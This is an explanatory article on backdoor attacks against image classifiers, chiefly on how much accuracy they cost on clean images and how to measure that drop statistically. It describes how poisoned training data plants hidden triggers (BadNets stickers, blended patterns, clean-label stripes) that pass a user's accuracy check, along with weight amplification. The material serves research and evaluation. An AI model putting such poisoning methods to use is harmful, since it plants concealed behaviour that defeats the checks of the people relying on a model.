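# Clean-Accuracy Drops Reported for Backdoor Attacks on Image Classifiers

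## Image-classifier backdoors and the accuracy they leave on clean images

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "stop sign" or "7". The classifiers in the backdoor literature are neural networks, whose answers depend on many adjustable numbers called weights. A developer trains the network with an optimization procedure that goes through a training set of labelled images many times and slightly adjusts the weights to bring the network's answers closer to the labels. Because a network can memorize its training images, the developer measures accuracy on a separate set of images, the held-out test set.

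A backdoor is an extra rule hidden in an image classifier's weights. The classifier behaves normally on clean images, but when an image contains the trigger, which may be a sticker, a few bright pixels or a faint pattern over the whole picture, it gives a label that the attacker chose in advance. The backdoor may lower the classifier's accuracy on clean images, and papers on these attacks commonly report a drop of less than one percentage point.

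### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Most later attacks are variations on the method in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists as the first backdoor poisoning attack. The attacker copies a random fraction of the training images, stamps the trigger on the copies, gives them the label that triggered images should receive, and adds them to the training set. Training then runs more or less as usual. In the first experiments, on handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner was dark in every ordinary digit, so that no clean image would set off the backdoor.

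The network picks up both rules because both contribute to the quantity that training minimizes. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (the initials stand for "systematization of knowledge"), wrote it as a sum over $n$ clean images and $m$ triggered ones:

$$\theta' = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(F_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}(F_\theta(\hat{x}_j), \hat{y}_j)$$

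Here $F_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as an answer moves away from its label. The clean images $x_i$ keep their correct labels $y_i$, while the triggered images $\hat{x}_j$ have the attacker's labels $\hat{y}_j$. With $m$ much smaller than $n$, the ordinary task dominates. A trigger that never occurs in clean images also reduces the conflict between the two sums, because the network can easily use it to tell triggered images from clean ones.

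Gu and colleagues explained how a backdoor could leave clean accuracy intact by describing two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that looks for the trigger, with a final layer that overrides the first network when the second detects the trigger. This design would lose no clean accuracy, but the attacker cannot build it because the user specifies the architecture, so one network has to do both jobs with one set of weights. In Gu and colleagues' digit classifiers, some first-layer filters did seem to specialize in the trigger. That makes it plausible that the drop in clean accuracy is small, but it does not guarantee that there is no drop.

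*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a standardized comparison of attacks and defences, divides attacks by how much of this process the attacker controls. In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker changes only the training data, for example by stamping a white square on 500 photographs, relabelling them "airplane" and publishing the dataset. In a training-controlled attack, the attacker also runs the training and may learn the trigger along with the model. One example is WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image. According to Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, WaNet's training warps and poisons 10% of the images, warps another 20% with added noise while keeping their correct labels, and leaves the rest unchanged.

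A clean-label attack is a data-poisoning attack in which every label stays correct. The attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the class the trigger is meant to produce. For example, if the attacker adds faint stripes to photographs of dogs labelled "dog", the network learns to associate stripes with dogs. NIST considers this the more realistic threat because attackers often cannot control the labels, but notes that it typically requires more poisoned images. The size of the class limits how many images the attacker can poison. Adding the trigger to every training image in one class would alter 10% of a training set with ten equal classes, or 1% of one with a hundred.

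*BadNets* doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Wu and colleagues list it under data poisoning because stamping and relabelling images only requires changing the training data. But Gu and colleagues allowed their attacker to alter anything about the training, and in some of the digit experiments they had to change the step size and batch size to get training to converge. Such changes can affect clean accuracy even without a trigger.

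### What the reported numbers measure

Two figures appear in nearly every paper. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that receive the attacker's chosen label. For a model $f$, a test set $D$, a function $T$ that applies the trigger and a target class $y_t$, the class that the attacker wants triggered images to receive, they are

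$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y], \qquad \text{attack success} = \frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{x\in D'}\mathbf{1}[f(T(x))=y_t]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ counts 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The set $D'$ should leave out images that belong to the target class already, as Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, do explicitly. A benign model, one trained without any backdoor, would label most of those images $y_t$ anyway, and with ten equal classes they would give it a success rate of nearly 10% for an attack that never took place.

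Even with that correction, the rate can be above zero for models trained on correct labels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) reports that such models classified triggered trucks as deer 0.1% of the time and triggered dogs as cats 6.1% of the time, through ordinary confusion between the classes.

The formula for attack success describes an all-to-one attack, in which triggered images of every class go to a single target. In an all-to-all attack, each class has its own target. Gu and colleagues tested this with digits, making a triggered 3 become a 4 and a triggered 4 become a 5. The network must still recognize the object in a triggered image to give the label the attacker intended. Gu and colleagues also tested a narrower attack, from one source digit to one target digit, for all 90 possible pairs.

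The poisoning ratio is the share of training images that carry the trigger. Wu and colleagues used five values from 0.1% to 10%, or 50 to 5,000 images in a training set of 50,000. *NT-ML* (2025) includes the poisoned images in the total it divides by, whereas Abad, Tajalli and colleagues divide by the size of the original set. If an attacker adds 5,000 triggered copies to 50,000 images, the first method gives 9.1% and the second 10%. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues avoided this discrepancy in their own experiments by replacing clean images with triggered ones, although this leaves the network fewer clean examples to learn from.

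The clean-accuracy drop is the clean accuracy of a benign model minus that of the backdoored model, in percentage points. If the benign model scores 94.0% and the backdoored one 93.4%, the drop is 0.6 points. The drop is sometimes negative, meaning the backdoored model scored higher.

### Why the attacker needs high clean accuracy

In the main scenario of *BadNets*, a user without enough computing power sends the design of a network to an outside trainer, who returns the trained weights $\Theta'$. The user does not fully trust the trainer and runs the network on held-out images $D_{valid}$ that the trainer has never had. The user accepts the model only if its accuracy $\mathcal{A}$ reaches a threshold $a^*$:

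$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta'}, D_{valid}) \ge a^*$$

The threshold may come from the user's knowledge of the field, a simpler model trained in-house, or a service contract. Because the held-out images carry no trigger, this check can catch a backdoor only if the backdoor lowers accuracy on clean images. Gu and colleagues also described a scenario in which the user downloads a trained model from a public repository and adapts it to a new task. The user can test the model on clean images first in that case as well.

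The user checks a model's accuracy against a fixed threshold $a^*$, but can't measure the drop without an honestly trained model for comparison. Suppose $a^*$ is 90%. If honest training would have given 94%, a backdoored model at 91% has lost three points and still passes. If honest training would have given 90.1%, a backdoored model that lost 0.3 points fails. The drop is a fair proxy for the user's check when the user knows roughly what honest training achieves, as with a well-studied benchmark, but a poor one for a new task.

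In data poisoning, the victim trains the model, so they don't receive a trained model that they could accept or refuse. They would still look at the data if the model tested badly. NIST similarly notes that anyone who monitors standard performance metrics will usually detect availability poisoning, which degrades a model on all inputs.

### The test datasets

A handful of public datasets supply most of the evidence.

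| Dataset | Content | Classes | Image size (pixels) | Test images | Images in one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale | 10 | 28 × 28 | 10,000 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 10 | 32 × 32 | 10,000 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | Objects, animals, plants, scenes | 100 | 32 × 32 | 10,000 | 100 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 15 × 15 to 250 × 250, often resized to 32 × 32 | 12,630 | 126 |
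| Tiny ImageNet | Reduced subset of ImageNet | 200 | 64 × 64 | 10,000 | 100 |
| ImageNet | Photographs of objects and animals | 1,000 | Varies, often cropped to 224 × 224 | 50,000 | 500 |

For ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, the test images come from the public validation set, which researchers normally use for testing. The GTSRB sizes come from the dataset's official page at the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum. Wu and colleagues list CIFAR-100 at 64 × 64, which is probably a mistake, since the original images are 32 × 32. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues deliberately enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 128 × 128 to suit networks pretrained on larger images. Because image sizes can differ between papers, absolute accuracies are hard to compare, even for datasets with the same name.

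Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, extracted the GTSRB images from about ten hours of driving video and kept 30 frames of each physical sign. They put all frames of a sign into the same subset to keep near-copies of training images out of the test set. At 30 frames each, the 12,630 test images show about 421 different signs, so errors are likely to cluster by sign. The classes are also unequal in size, so a network can do badly on a rare class without losing much overall accuracy.

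A one-point drop in clean accuracy adds proportionally more errors when the original accuracy is higher. Wu and colleagues' benign PreAct-ResNet18 network reached 98.11% on GTSRB and 57.81% on Tiny ImageNet. Losing one point would increase the number of errors by about half on GTSRB and by just over 2% on Tiny ImageNet.

Research on backdoor defences has also mostly used the easier datasets. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a different study from the 2023 one, reviewed 183 papers on these defences. Over 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while about 20% of the papers used ImageNet.

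### Where the one-point claim comes from

An early form of the claim appears in the introduction to *BadNets*, where Gu and colleagues wrote that a backdoored network could reliably recognize triggers such as a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign with "less than 1% drop in accuracy on clean (nonbackdoored) images". The 2019 journal version, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, ties the figure specifically to the yellow Post-it note, names a benign network as the comparison, and adds that the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

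That statement covers only one trigger, and a different sticker lowered the same system's accuracy on clean images by more than one percentage point. The system was a detector that sorted American road signs into three broad groups, and its 8,612 images do not come from GTSRB. The original wording is also unclear about whether "1%" means one percentage point or one percent of the benign accuracy. The two readings hardly differ at 90% accuracy, but at 58% a relative loss of 1% is only 0.58 points. The figure is usually read as percentage points, which fits the definition of the drop.

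Abad, Tajalli and colleagues later made the claim more broadly, after training 11,120 backdoored models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet and comparing their mean clean accuracy with that of benign models. They reported a loss of less than 1% in almost all cases; the exception was a ResNet on Tiny ImageNet, which lost around two points. This is much broader evidence than a test of one sticker on a stop sign. Still, the means combine different triggers, and on Tiny ImageNet triggers in the corners of the image mostly failed. Accuracy drops should be reported with attack success rates, because a small drop in a model that never learned the backdoor is little evidence of how much a working backdoor reduces accuracy.

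By 2025 the one-point figure had also become a criterion for success. Xu and colleagues studied attacks that change only the labels of training images, not the images themselves, and compared methods on a checklist that included a clean-accuracy drop of at most 1%. Their own method passed, while the three earlier methods on the list failed. The baselines they tested lost more than five points even on the datasets where the attacks worked. Researchers who treat one point as the limit for success have a reason to tune an attack until it meets the limit and publish that version. Published drops are therefore likely to be smaller than those from a backdoor planted without such tuning.

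## How to measure a clean-accuracy drop

An error in either of the two measured accuracies changes the clean-accuracy drop. A drop of 0.3 points may come from the backdoor, from a benign run that scored high by chance, or from a baseline that someone else trained with different settings.

### The procedure

The comparison needs a matched baseline, which is a benign model with the same architecture, data, schedule and number of epochs (passes through the training set) as the backdoored one. For one attack on one dataset, the steps are:

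1. Train the benign model on the clean training set. Decide beforehand how long to train and at which epoch to test.
2. Train the backdoored model in the same way, changing only what the attack requires.
3. Test both models on the same untriggered images.
4. Subtract the backdoored model's accuracy from the benign model's.
5. Repeat with new seeds (the seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run) and average the results.
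6. Measure the attack success rate of each backdoored model and report it beside the drop.

With $k$ runs of each model, the estimated drop is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{s=1}^{k} A(f_s) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{s=1}^{k} A(f'_s)$$

where $f_s$ are the benign models, $f'_s$ the backdoored ones, and $A$ is clean accuracy in percent.

The second step is hard because poisoning can change how long the model trains or how many clean images it learns from. Suppose an attacker adds 5,000 triggered copies to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. With 128 images per weight update, an epoch grows from 391 updates to 430, so after the same number of epochs the backdoored model has had 10% more updates. If the attacker replaces 5,000 images instead, the number of updates stays the same, but the model has only 45,000 clean images to learn from. The right baseline for the victim's accuracy loss is a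 benign model trained on all 50,000 images, because the victim would have used them all without the attack. Training a second benign model on the remaining 45,000 would separate the loss due to the missing images from the loss due to the trigger.

Some attackers start from a trained benign model and retrain it on triggered images. The original model is then a poor baseline, because extra training can change accuracy by itself. The baseline should instead be the benign model trained for the same number of extra epochs on clean images.

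Each repetition should also poison a new random selection of images. Wu and colleagues noted that an attack's performance often varies widely from one selection to another. In their tests, how the images were chosen mattered more at a poisoning ratio of 1% than at 10%.

The attack success rate shows whether the network learned the backdoor. *TROJANZOO*, another standardized comparison, by Pang, Zhang and colleagues, tested one attack on CIFAR-10 with a faint 3 × 3-pixel trigger. Only 11.5% of triggered images went to the target class, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. *TROJANZOO* also varied the share of triggered training images and found that attackers could raise the success rate a lot by giving up a little clean accuracy. Comparing the clean-accuracy drops of two attacks is therefore fair only when their success rates are similar.

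### Sampling error

The test images are a sample of those the classifier could meet, and another sample would give a slightly different accuracy. If a model classifies each image correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, the number of correct answers among $n$ images follows a binomial distribution. The standard error of the accuracy is then

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and about 95% of samples give an accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked this formula on three classification tasks by repeatedly resampling the data, and it matched the observed spread reasonably well.

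If all a reader has is two accuracies, the cautious course is to treat their errors as independent. The standard error of the drop is then $\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}$, or about 1.41 times that of one accuracy. For the benign PreAct-ResNet18 networks of Wu and colleagues, this gives:

| Dataset | Benign accuracy (%) | Standard error of the accuracy (points) | Standard error of a drop (points) | 95% margin of a drop (points) |
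|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.65 | 0.24 | 0.34 | ±0.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.97 | 0.45 | 0.64 | ±1.26 |
| GTSRB | 98.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 | ±0.34 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 57.81 | 0.49 | 0.70 | ±1.37 |

On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two bare accuracies can't distinguish a one-point drop from no drop at all.

The GTSRB figures understate the uncertainty. Errors on GTSRB probably cluster by sign, and correlated errors make the distribution wider, as Bouthillier and colleagues point out. If the model got all 30 frames of each sign either right or wrong together, the test set would be equivalent to only 421 independent images, and the standard error of the accuracy would be 0.66 points instead of 0.12. The true standard error lies between these two values, and resampling whole signs rather than single frames would give an estimate of it.

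### Comparing the models image by image

The independent calculation wastes information, because both models see the same images. Most images are easy for both or hard for both, and these cancel in the subtraction. Only the images on which one model is right and the other wrong affect the drop. Let $b$ be the number that only the benign model gets right and $c$ the number that only the backdoored model gets right. Then

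$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

For example, suppose that out of 10,000 test images, $b = 250$ are classified correctly only by the clean model and $c = 200$ only by the backdoored model. The drop is 50 images, or 0.5 points, with a standard error of $\sqrt{449.75}/10{,}000$, or about 0.21 points. The 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 0.92 points, so the data support a real drop of less than one point. The standard error for independent samples, 0.34 points, would give an interval from −0.18 to 1.18, which would not support either a real drop or a drop of less than one point. McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired results like these, divides $b - c$ by $\sqrt{b + c}$, which gives 2.36. If the models were equally accurate, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

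The calculation requires each model's prediction for each image, which a table of accuracies doesn't contain. Wu and colleagues let readers download their backdoored models, so anyone with a matched benign model could count $b$ and $c$.

### Variation between seeds

The paired interval describes only the two models compared, but a claim about an attack covers every model the same training recipe could produce. Those models vary because a new seed changes the starting weights, the order of the images and any random cropping or flipping.

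The largest measurement of this variation is in Jordan (2023), *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*. Jordan trained a nine-layer ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, for 64 epochs each time, changing only the seed. Mean accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. When training lasted only four epochs, the standard deviation rose to 0.56 points. For 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, mean accuracy was 71.0% and the standard deviation was 0.12 points.

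In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) found slightly more variation on CIFAR-10 with a similar network. Over 500 seeds, accuracy averaged 90.70% with a standard deviation of 0.20 points. Runs near 90.5% were about as common as runs near 91.0%, so the seed alone could explain a half-point difference. Over 10,000 seeds with half the training time, accuracies ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. On ImageNet, the standard deviation was about 0.1 points for each of three pretrained networks, with 50 seeds per network. That is probably an underestimate for training from scratch, because all runs of a network started from the same pretrained weights.

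Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan tested this idea by splitting the CIFAR-10 test set in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. This is strong evidence that, in fully trained networks, a high-scoring seed mostly happens to suit the particular test images. Jordan estimated that accuracy on the whole population from which test images are drawn varied between runs by only about 0.03 points, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. After four epochs, however, it varied by 0.52 points, so briefly trained networks did differ in quality.

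Jordan's results also show how seed variation relates to the sampling errors above. The binomial formula overstated the variance between runs by a factor of about 2.5 because it treats all images as equally difficult, whereas only borderline images change from right to wrong with the seed. The paired formula does better. Jordan found that errors on different images were nearly independent across runs, and from this predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points. That figure implies that two benign networks differ in correctness on about 420 of the 10,000 images, close to the 450 in the example. The paired standard error therefore already includes most of the seed variation for fully trained networks, so adding the two would count that variation twice. But Jordan trained only benign networks, and backdoored ones may be less stable.

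Training the clean and backdoored models with the same seed doesn't remove the random variation between runs. Jordan multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001 and trained the network for 128 epochs. It disagreed with the network trained without that change on 5.14% of test images, almost as much as two networks with different seeds disagreed with each other (5.19%). Poisoned images disturb training far more than such a small change to one weight.

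### How many seeds to run

The number of runs depends on the size of the difference and the spread between seeds. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, gives a formula for the smallest difference that $k$ runs of each model can reliably detect. Solved for $k$, it becomes

$$k \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,(s_A^2 + s_B^2)}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference to detect, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations between seeds, $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false alarms and $\beta$ the accepted rate of misses. The $z$ terms are the matching points of the normal distribution. With the usual 5% false alarms and 20% misses, the first factor is 7.85. Huang trained three architectures 50 times each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and found standard deviations from 0.13 to 0.69 points.

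The formula is somewhat optimistic when there are few runs, because three or four runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The last column below uses the t-distribution to correct for this and assumes that both models have the same spread.

| Training | Source | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Runs of each model to detect a 0.5-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Jordan | 0.12 | 3 |
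| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | Jordan | 0.15 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, longer training | Picard | 0.20 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, shorter training | Picard | 0.23 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | Jordan | 0.56 | 21 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ConvNeXt-Tiny | Huang | 0.69 | 31 |

Three to five runs of each model are thus enough to detect a half-point drop on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. Checking the one-point claim often takes more, because the number of runs needed depends on how far the drop is from one point. Distinguishing a drop of 0.8 points from a drop of 1.0 takes about ten runs of each model if the standard deviation is 0.15.

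Three runs can also be too few to show which of two classifiers is more accurate. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compares two versions of a classifier over three seeds on a dataset of artistic renderings of ImageNet classes. The mean difference was 0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.62 to 0.82.

Both the benign and the backdoored models need to be trained more than once. Pang and colleagues averaged over ten backdoored models in each setting. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.15 points across training runs, the standard error of the drop is 0.21 points with one model of each kind, 0.16 with ten backdoored models and one benign model, and 0.07 with ten of each.

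For the final comparison, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend Welch's t-test, which allows the two models to vary by different amounts:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/N_1 + s_2^2/N_2}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$, $s$ and $N$ are the mean, standard deviation and number of runs in each group. The source discusses reinforcement learning, but the statistics are the same. A statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that there is no drop, since the experiment may have been too small to detect one. To support a claim that the drop is less than one point, the whole confidence interval for the drop should lie below one point.

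Large comparisons also produce false alarms. Wu and colleagues set out a grid of twelve attacks, five poisoning ratios, four datasets and four architectures, which makes up to 960 combinations. If none of the attacks affected clean accuracy, a 5% test would still flag about 48 of the 960 combinations. Colas and colleagues suggest dividing the threshold by the number of tests.

The t-test also works best when results are roughly bell-shaped. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each and often found results that were not. Publishing the individual accuracies is therefore safer than publishing only a mean and a standard deviation.

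### Absolute and relative loss

If the benign accuracy is $A$ percent, a drop of $\Delta$ points increases the number of errors by a fraction $\Delta/(100 - A)$. A one-point drop therefore increases errors by 53% on GTSRB, where the benign accuracy is 98.11%, and by about 2% on Tiny ImageNet, where it is 57.81%.

Expressing the loss as a share of the original accuracy reverses the order. A one-point drop is 1.0% of 98.11 but 1.7% of 57.81, so the drop on Tiny ImageNet seems larger. An author could choose whichever relative measure makes the result look better. Reporting the absolute drop and the benign accuracy lets readers calculate both measures.

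### Faults to look for in a published drop

- The paper has no baseline. A statement that the backdoored model "still reaches 93%" is compatible with a loss of two points or none.

- The baseline comes from somewhere else, as in one ImageNet comparison. Wu and colleagues' benign PreAct-ResNet18 reached 93.65% on CIFAR-10, while Pang and colleagues' benign ResNet18 reached 95.37% with a different division of the data. Swapping these baselines would move a drop by 1.72 points, enough to create or hide a violation of the one-point rule.

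- The two models had different training schedules. Picard's networks lost 0.68 points on average when the training time was halved. Changes to data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of training images, can matter far more. Without it, Jordan's networks averaged 87.5% instead of 94.42%. An attacker might turn off cropping to keep a corner trigger in the picture. Unless the benign model also trains without cropping, the loss will look like the cost of the backdoor.

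- The authors chose the best checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, by its test accuracy. Huang avoided this by deciding in advance to use the final epoch. Picking the best of several seeds has a similar effect. With a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the best of ten runs will be about 0.23 points above average, and if only the backdoored model gets this treatment, the drop shrinks by that amount. The gain would mostly vanish on a user's private test images, as Jordan's split test shows. Tuning the attack's settings but not the baseline's can also shrink the drop.

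- The result rests on one seed. With standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.20 points, two benign CIFAR-10 models will often differ by 0.2 points, and about one pair in twenty by more than 0.4 to 0.55. In simulations based on five machine-learning tasks, Bouthillier and colleagues found that single-run comparisons reported a nonexistent improvement about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful ones.

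- The average hides one class. On CIFAR-10, a class can lose ten points while overall accuracy falls by one. On ImageNet, a network could fail on every image of a class and lose at most 0.1 points overall. In one published attack, a single class of traffic signs lost 12 points. Per-class results need their own error estimates, though, because they rest on fewer images: the standard error is about 0.8 points for a CIFAR-10 class at 93.65% accuracy and 6.4 points for an ImageNet class of 50 images at 71%. They also vary between runs. *Fair Comparison* (2021) documents such differences among ten trained copies of one network, and Coakley and Gundersen cite earlier experiments in which hardware and software effects alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9% but accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%.

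## Original figures for BadNets, blended and other data-poisoning attacks

Later comparisons often re-run five data-poisoning attacks: BadNets, the blended attack, the label-consistent attack, SIG and SSBA. None of the five original papers gives an exact clean-accuracy drop for CIFAR-10 or GTSRB. They use other datasets, omit the benign accuracy, or give only a lower limit for the backdoored accuracy. Most of the drops they report are under one percentage point, but several are between two and four.

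### BadNets on handwritten digits

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST and a network of two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The benign network classified 99.5% of test digits correctly. They then backdoored the network 90 times with a single bright pixel, once for each pair of source and target digits. The clean error of these networks ranged from 0.05 points below the benign network's to 0.17 points above it. In the 2019 journal version, Gu and colleagues gave the same result as error rates of 0.45% to 0.67%, against 0.5% for the benign network. The backdoor failed most often when the target was to turn a 1 into a 5, but even then only 0.09% of triggered images did not receive the attacker's label.

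At 99.5% accuracy, the 95% margin of error on a drop is about 0.2 points, so even the largest of the 90 drops could be due to chance. MNIST is also a lenient test of the one-point claim because the benign network misclassified only about 50 of the 10,000 test images.

In the all-to-all attack, which relabels each triggered digit as the next one, average clean error fell from 0.50% to 0.48%. The original paper's text gives the fall as 0.03 points, and the journal text gives the new error as 0.47%. These differences come from rounding, since the ten class errors in the table average 0.505% for the benign network and 0.478% for the backdoored one. About 99.4% of triggered images received the attacker's label.

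Gu and colleagues did not state the poisoning ratio for these attacks, but they plotted error rates for training sets with 10%, 33% and 50% triggered images. As the share of triggered images rose, clean error rose and error on triggered images fell. The plotted rates range from about 0.5% to 1.1%, so on this easy task even 50% triggered images lowered clean accuracy by less than a percentage point.

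### BadNets on American traffic signs

The "less than 1%" statement comes from the road-sign experiment, which used a detector called Faster R-CNN. The detector extracts features from a whole street photograph, proposes regions that may contain a sign, and classifies each region as a stop sign, speed-limit sign, warning sign or no sign. Because it can miss a sign entirely, its accuracy is not directly comparable with that of GTSRB classifiers, which receive one cropped sign at a time.

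Gu and colleagues used a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower as the trigger. They pasted it near the bottom of the sign at about the size of a Post-it note, scaled to the sign but not tilted with it. They relabelled stop signs carrying the trigger as speed-limit signs. In the 2017 workshop version, they report putting the yellow square on every stop sign in the training set but give no poisoning ratio for the whole set.

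The benign detector reached 90.0%. The backdoored detectors reached 89.3% with the yellow square (a drop of 0.7 points), 87.1% with the bomb (a drop of 2.9 points) and 90.2% with the flower (a gain of 0.2 points). All three classified over 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The claim in the introduction holds for the yellow square and the flower but not for the bomb.

In a random-target attack, Gu and colleagues put a yellow square on signs of all three classes and gave each sign a randomly chosen wrong label. Clean accuracy fell by 3.6 points to 86.4%. The backdoored detector classified only 1.3% of signs with the square correctly. The square itself caused part of this failure, since it also lowered the benign detector's accuracy to 82.0%. Random labels may reduce clean accuracy more because the network can't learn a single answer for the trigger, but Gu and colleagues did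 not test this explanation.

Accuracy fell much more in one class than it did on average. With the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which doubled the errors in that class. The plain mean of the three class accuracies fell by 4.3 points, so the published average drop of 2.9 points evidently gives speed-limit signs less weight than the other classes. Speed-limit signs lost the most accuracy with every trigger, even though they were the attack's target class and the extra training images with that label might have been expected to make the detector favour it.

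Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg later repeated the single-target attacks for their public code, with a slightly different implementation and data split. They described the results as "pretty close" to the paper's, but the pattern of accuracy drops changed. The table shows the drop for each class, in percentage points.

| Trigger and experiment | Stop | Speed limit | Warning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
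| Yellow square, paper | 1.9 | 5.4 | −2.3 | 0.7 |
| Bomb, paper | 1.3 | 12.0 | −0.4 | 2.9 |
| Flower, paper | −0.2 | 3.6 | −2.1 | −0.2 |
| Yellow square, re-run | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | Not given |
| Bomb, re-run | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.5 | Not given |
| Flower, re-run | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.4 | Not given |

The 12-point loss disappeared in the re-run, where the bomb detector did slightly better than the benign one on speed-limit signs. The benign detector scored 83.3% on that class, five points lower than in the paper. Such a shift without any attack suggests that much of the original loss came from the particular training run or test images. But the yellow square now reduced accuracy by more than one point in all three classes. Its average drop must be between 1.2 and 2.3 points, however the classes are weighted, so the trigger behind the original claim exceeded the one-point limit in the authors' own re-run.

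The journal version kept the original traffic-sign figures, including an apparent error. The benign detector's accuracy on stop signs is 89.7% in the table for the single-target attacks but 87.8% in the table for the random-target attack, although both tables give an average of 90.0%.

### Retraining the traffic-sign network

Gu and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor survives transfer learning, in which a user adapts a trained network to a new task. They kept the convolutional layers of the backdoored American network and retrained the fully connected layers on clean Swedish signs in five classes. They did the same with the benign American network as a baseline. The backdoored network reached 74.9% accuracy on clean Swedish signs, 2.2 points above the baseline's 72.7%. On triggered signs it reached 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the baseline.

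The backdoor probably did not cause the gain. Accuracy rose by 13.7 points on mandatory signs but fell by 4.6 on warning signs. With only one network of each kind and such varied results across classes, a two-point difference in either direction is weak evidence of an effect.

To strengthen the attack, Gu and colleagues found the neurons in the American network that responded to the trigger and multiplied their input weights by a factor $k$ before the retraining. This goes beyond data poisoning because the attacker edits the weights directly.

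| Factor $k$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Drop from the 72.7% baseline (points) | Accuracy on triggered signs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9 | −2.2 | 61.6 |
| 10 | 71.3 | 1.4 | 49.7 |
| 20 | 68.3 | 4.4 | 45.1 |
| 50 | 62.4 | 10.3 | 34.3 |
| 100 | 59.4 | 13.3 | 30.8 |

Twentyfold amplification lowered clean accuracy by 6.6 points compared with the unamplified backdoor and 4.4 points compared with the benign baseline. Gu and colleagues summarized this as a 3% loss on clean images in return for a 25% loss on triggered ones. The 25% figure matches the difference from the baseline, but the 3% figure matches neither comparison. They had expected little harm to clean accuracy because the amplified neurons seemed to respond only to the trigger. The steady loss suggests that clean signs also activate those neurons somewhat.

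### Blending a pattern into the whole image

Instead of pasting a patch, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed a pattern $k$ into the entire image $x$:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

The blend ratio $\alpha$ sets how visible the pattern is. The attacker can use a small ratio in the training images, so that people are less likely to notice the pattern, and a larger one when activating the backdoor. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise as patterns.

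The attack targeted DeepID, a face-recognition network trained on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. An answer counted as correct only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85. This is stricter than ordinary accuracy, so a backdoor that only made the network less confident would also lower the score. Without a backdoor, the network scored 97.83%.

Chen and colleagues added between 115 and 1,154 poisoned images, or roughly 0.02% to 0.19% of the training data. The drops for the two patterns, in points, were:

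| Pattern and training blend ratio | 115 images | 230 images | 577 images | 1,154 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty, 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2.24 |
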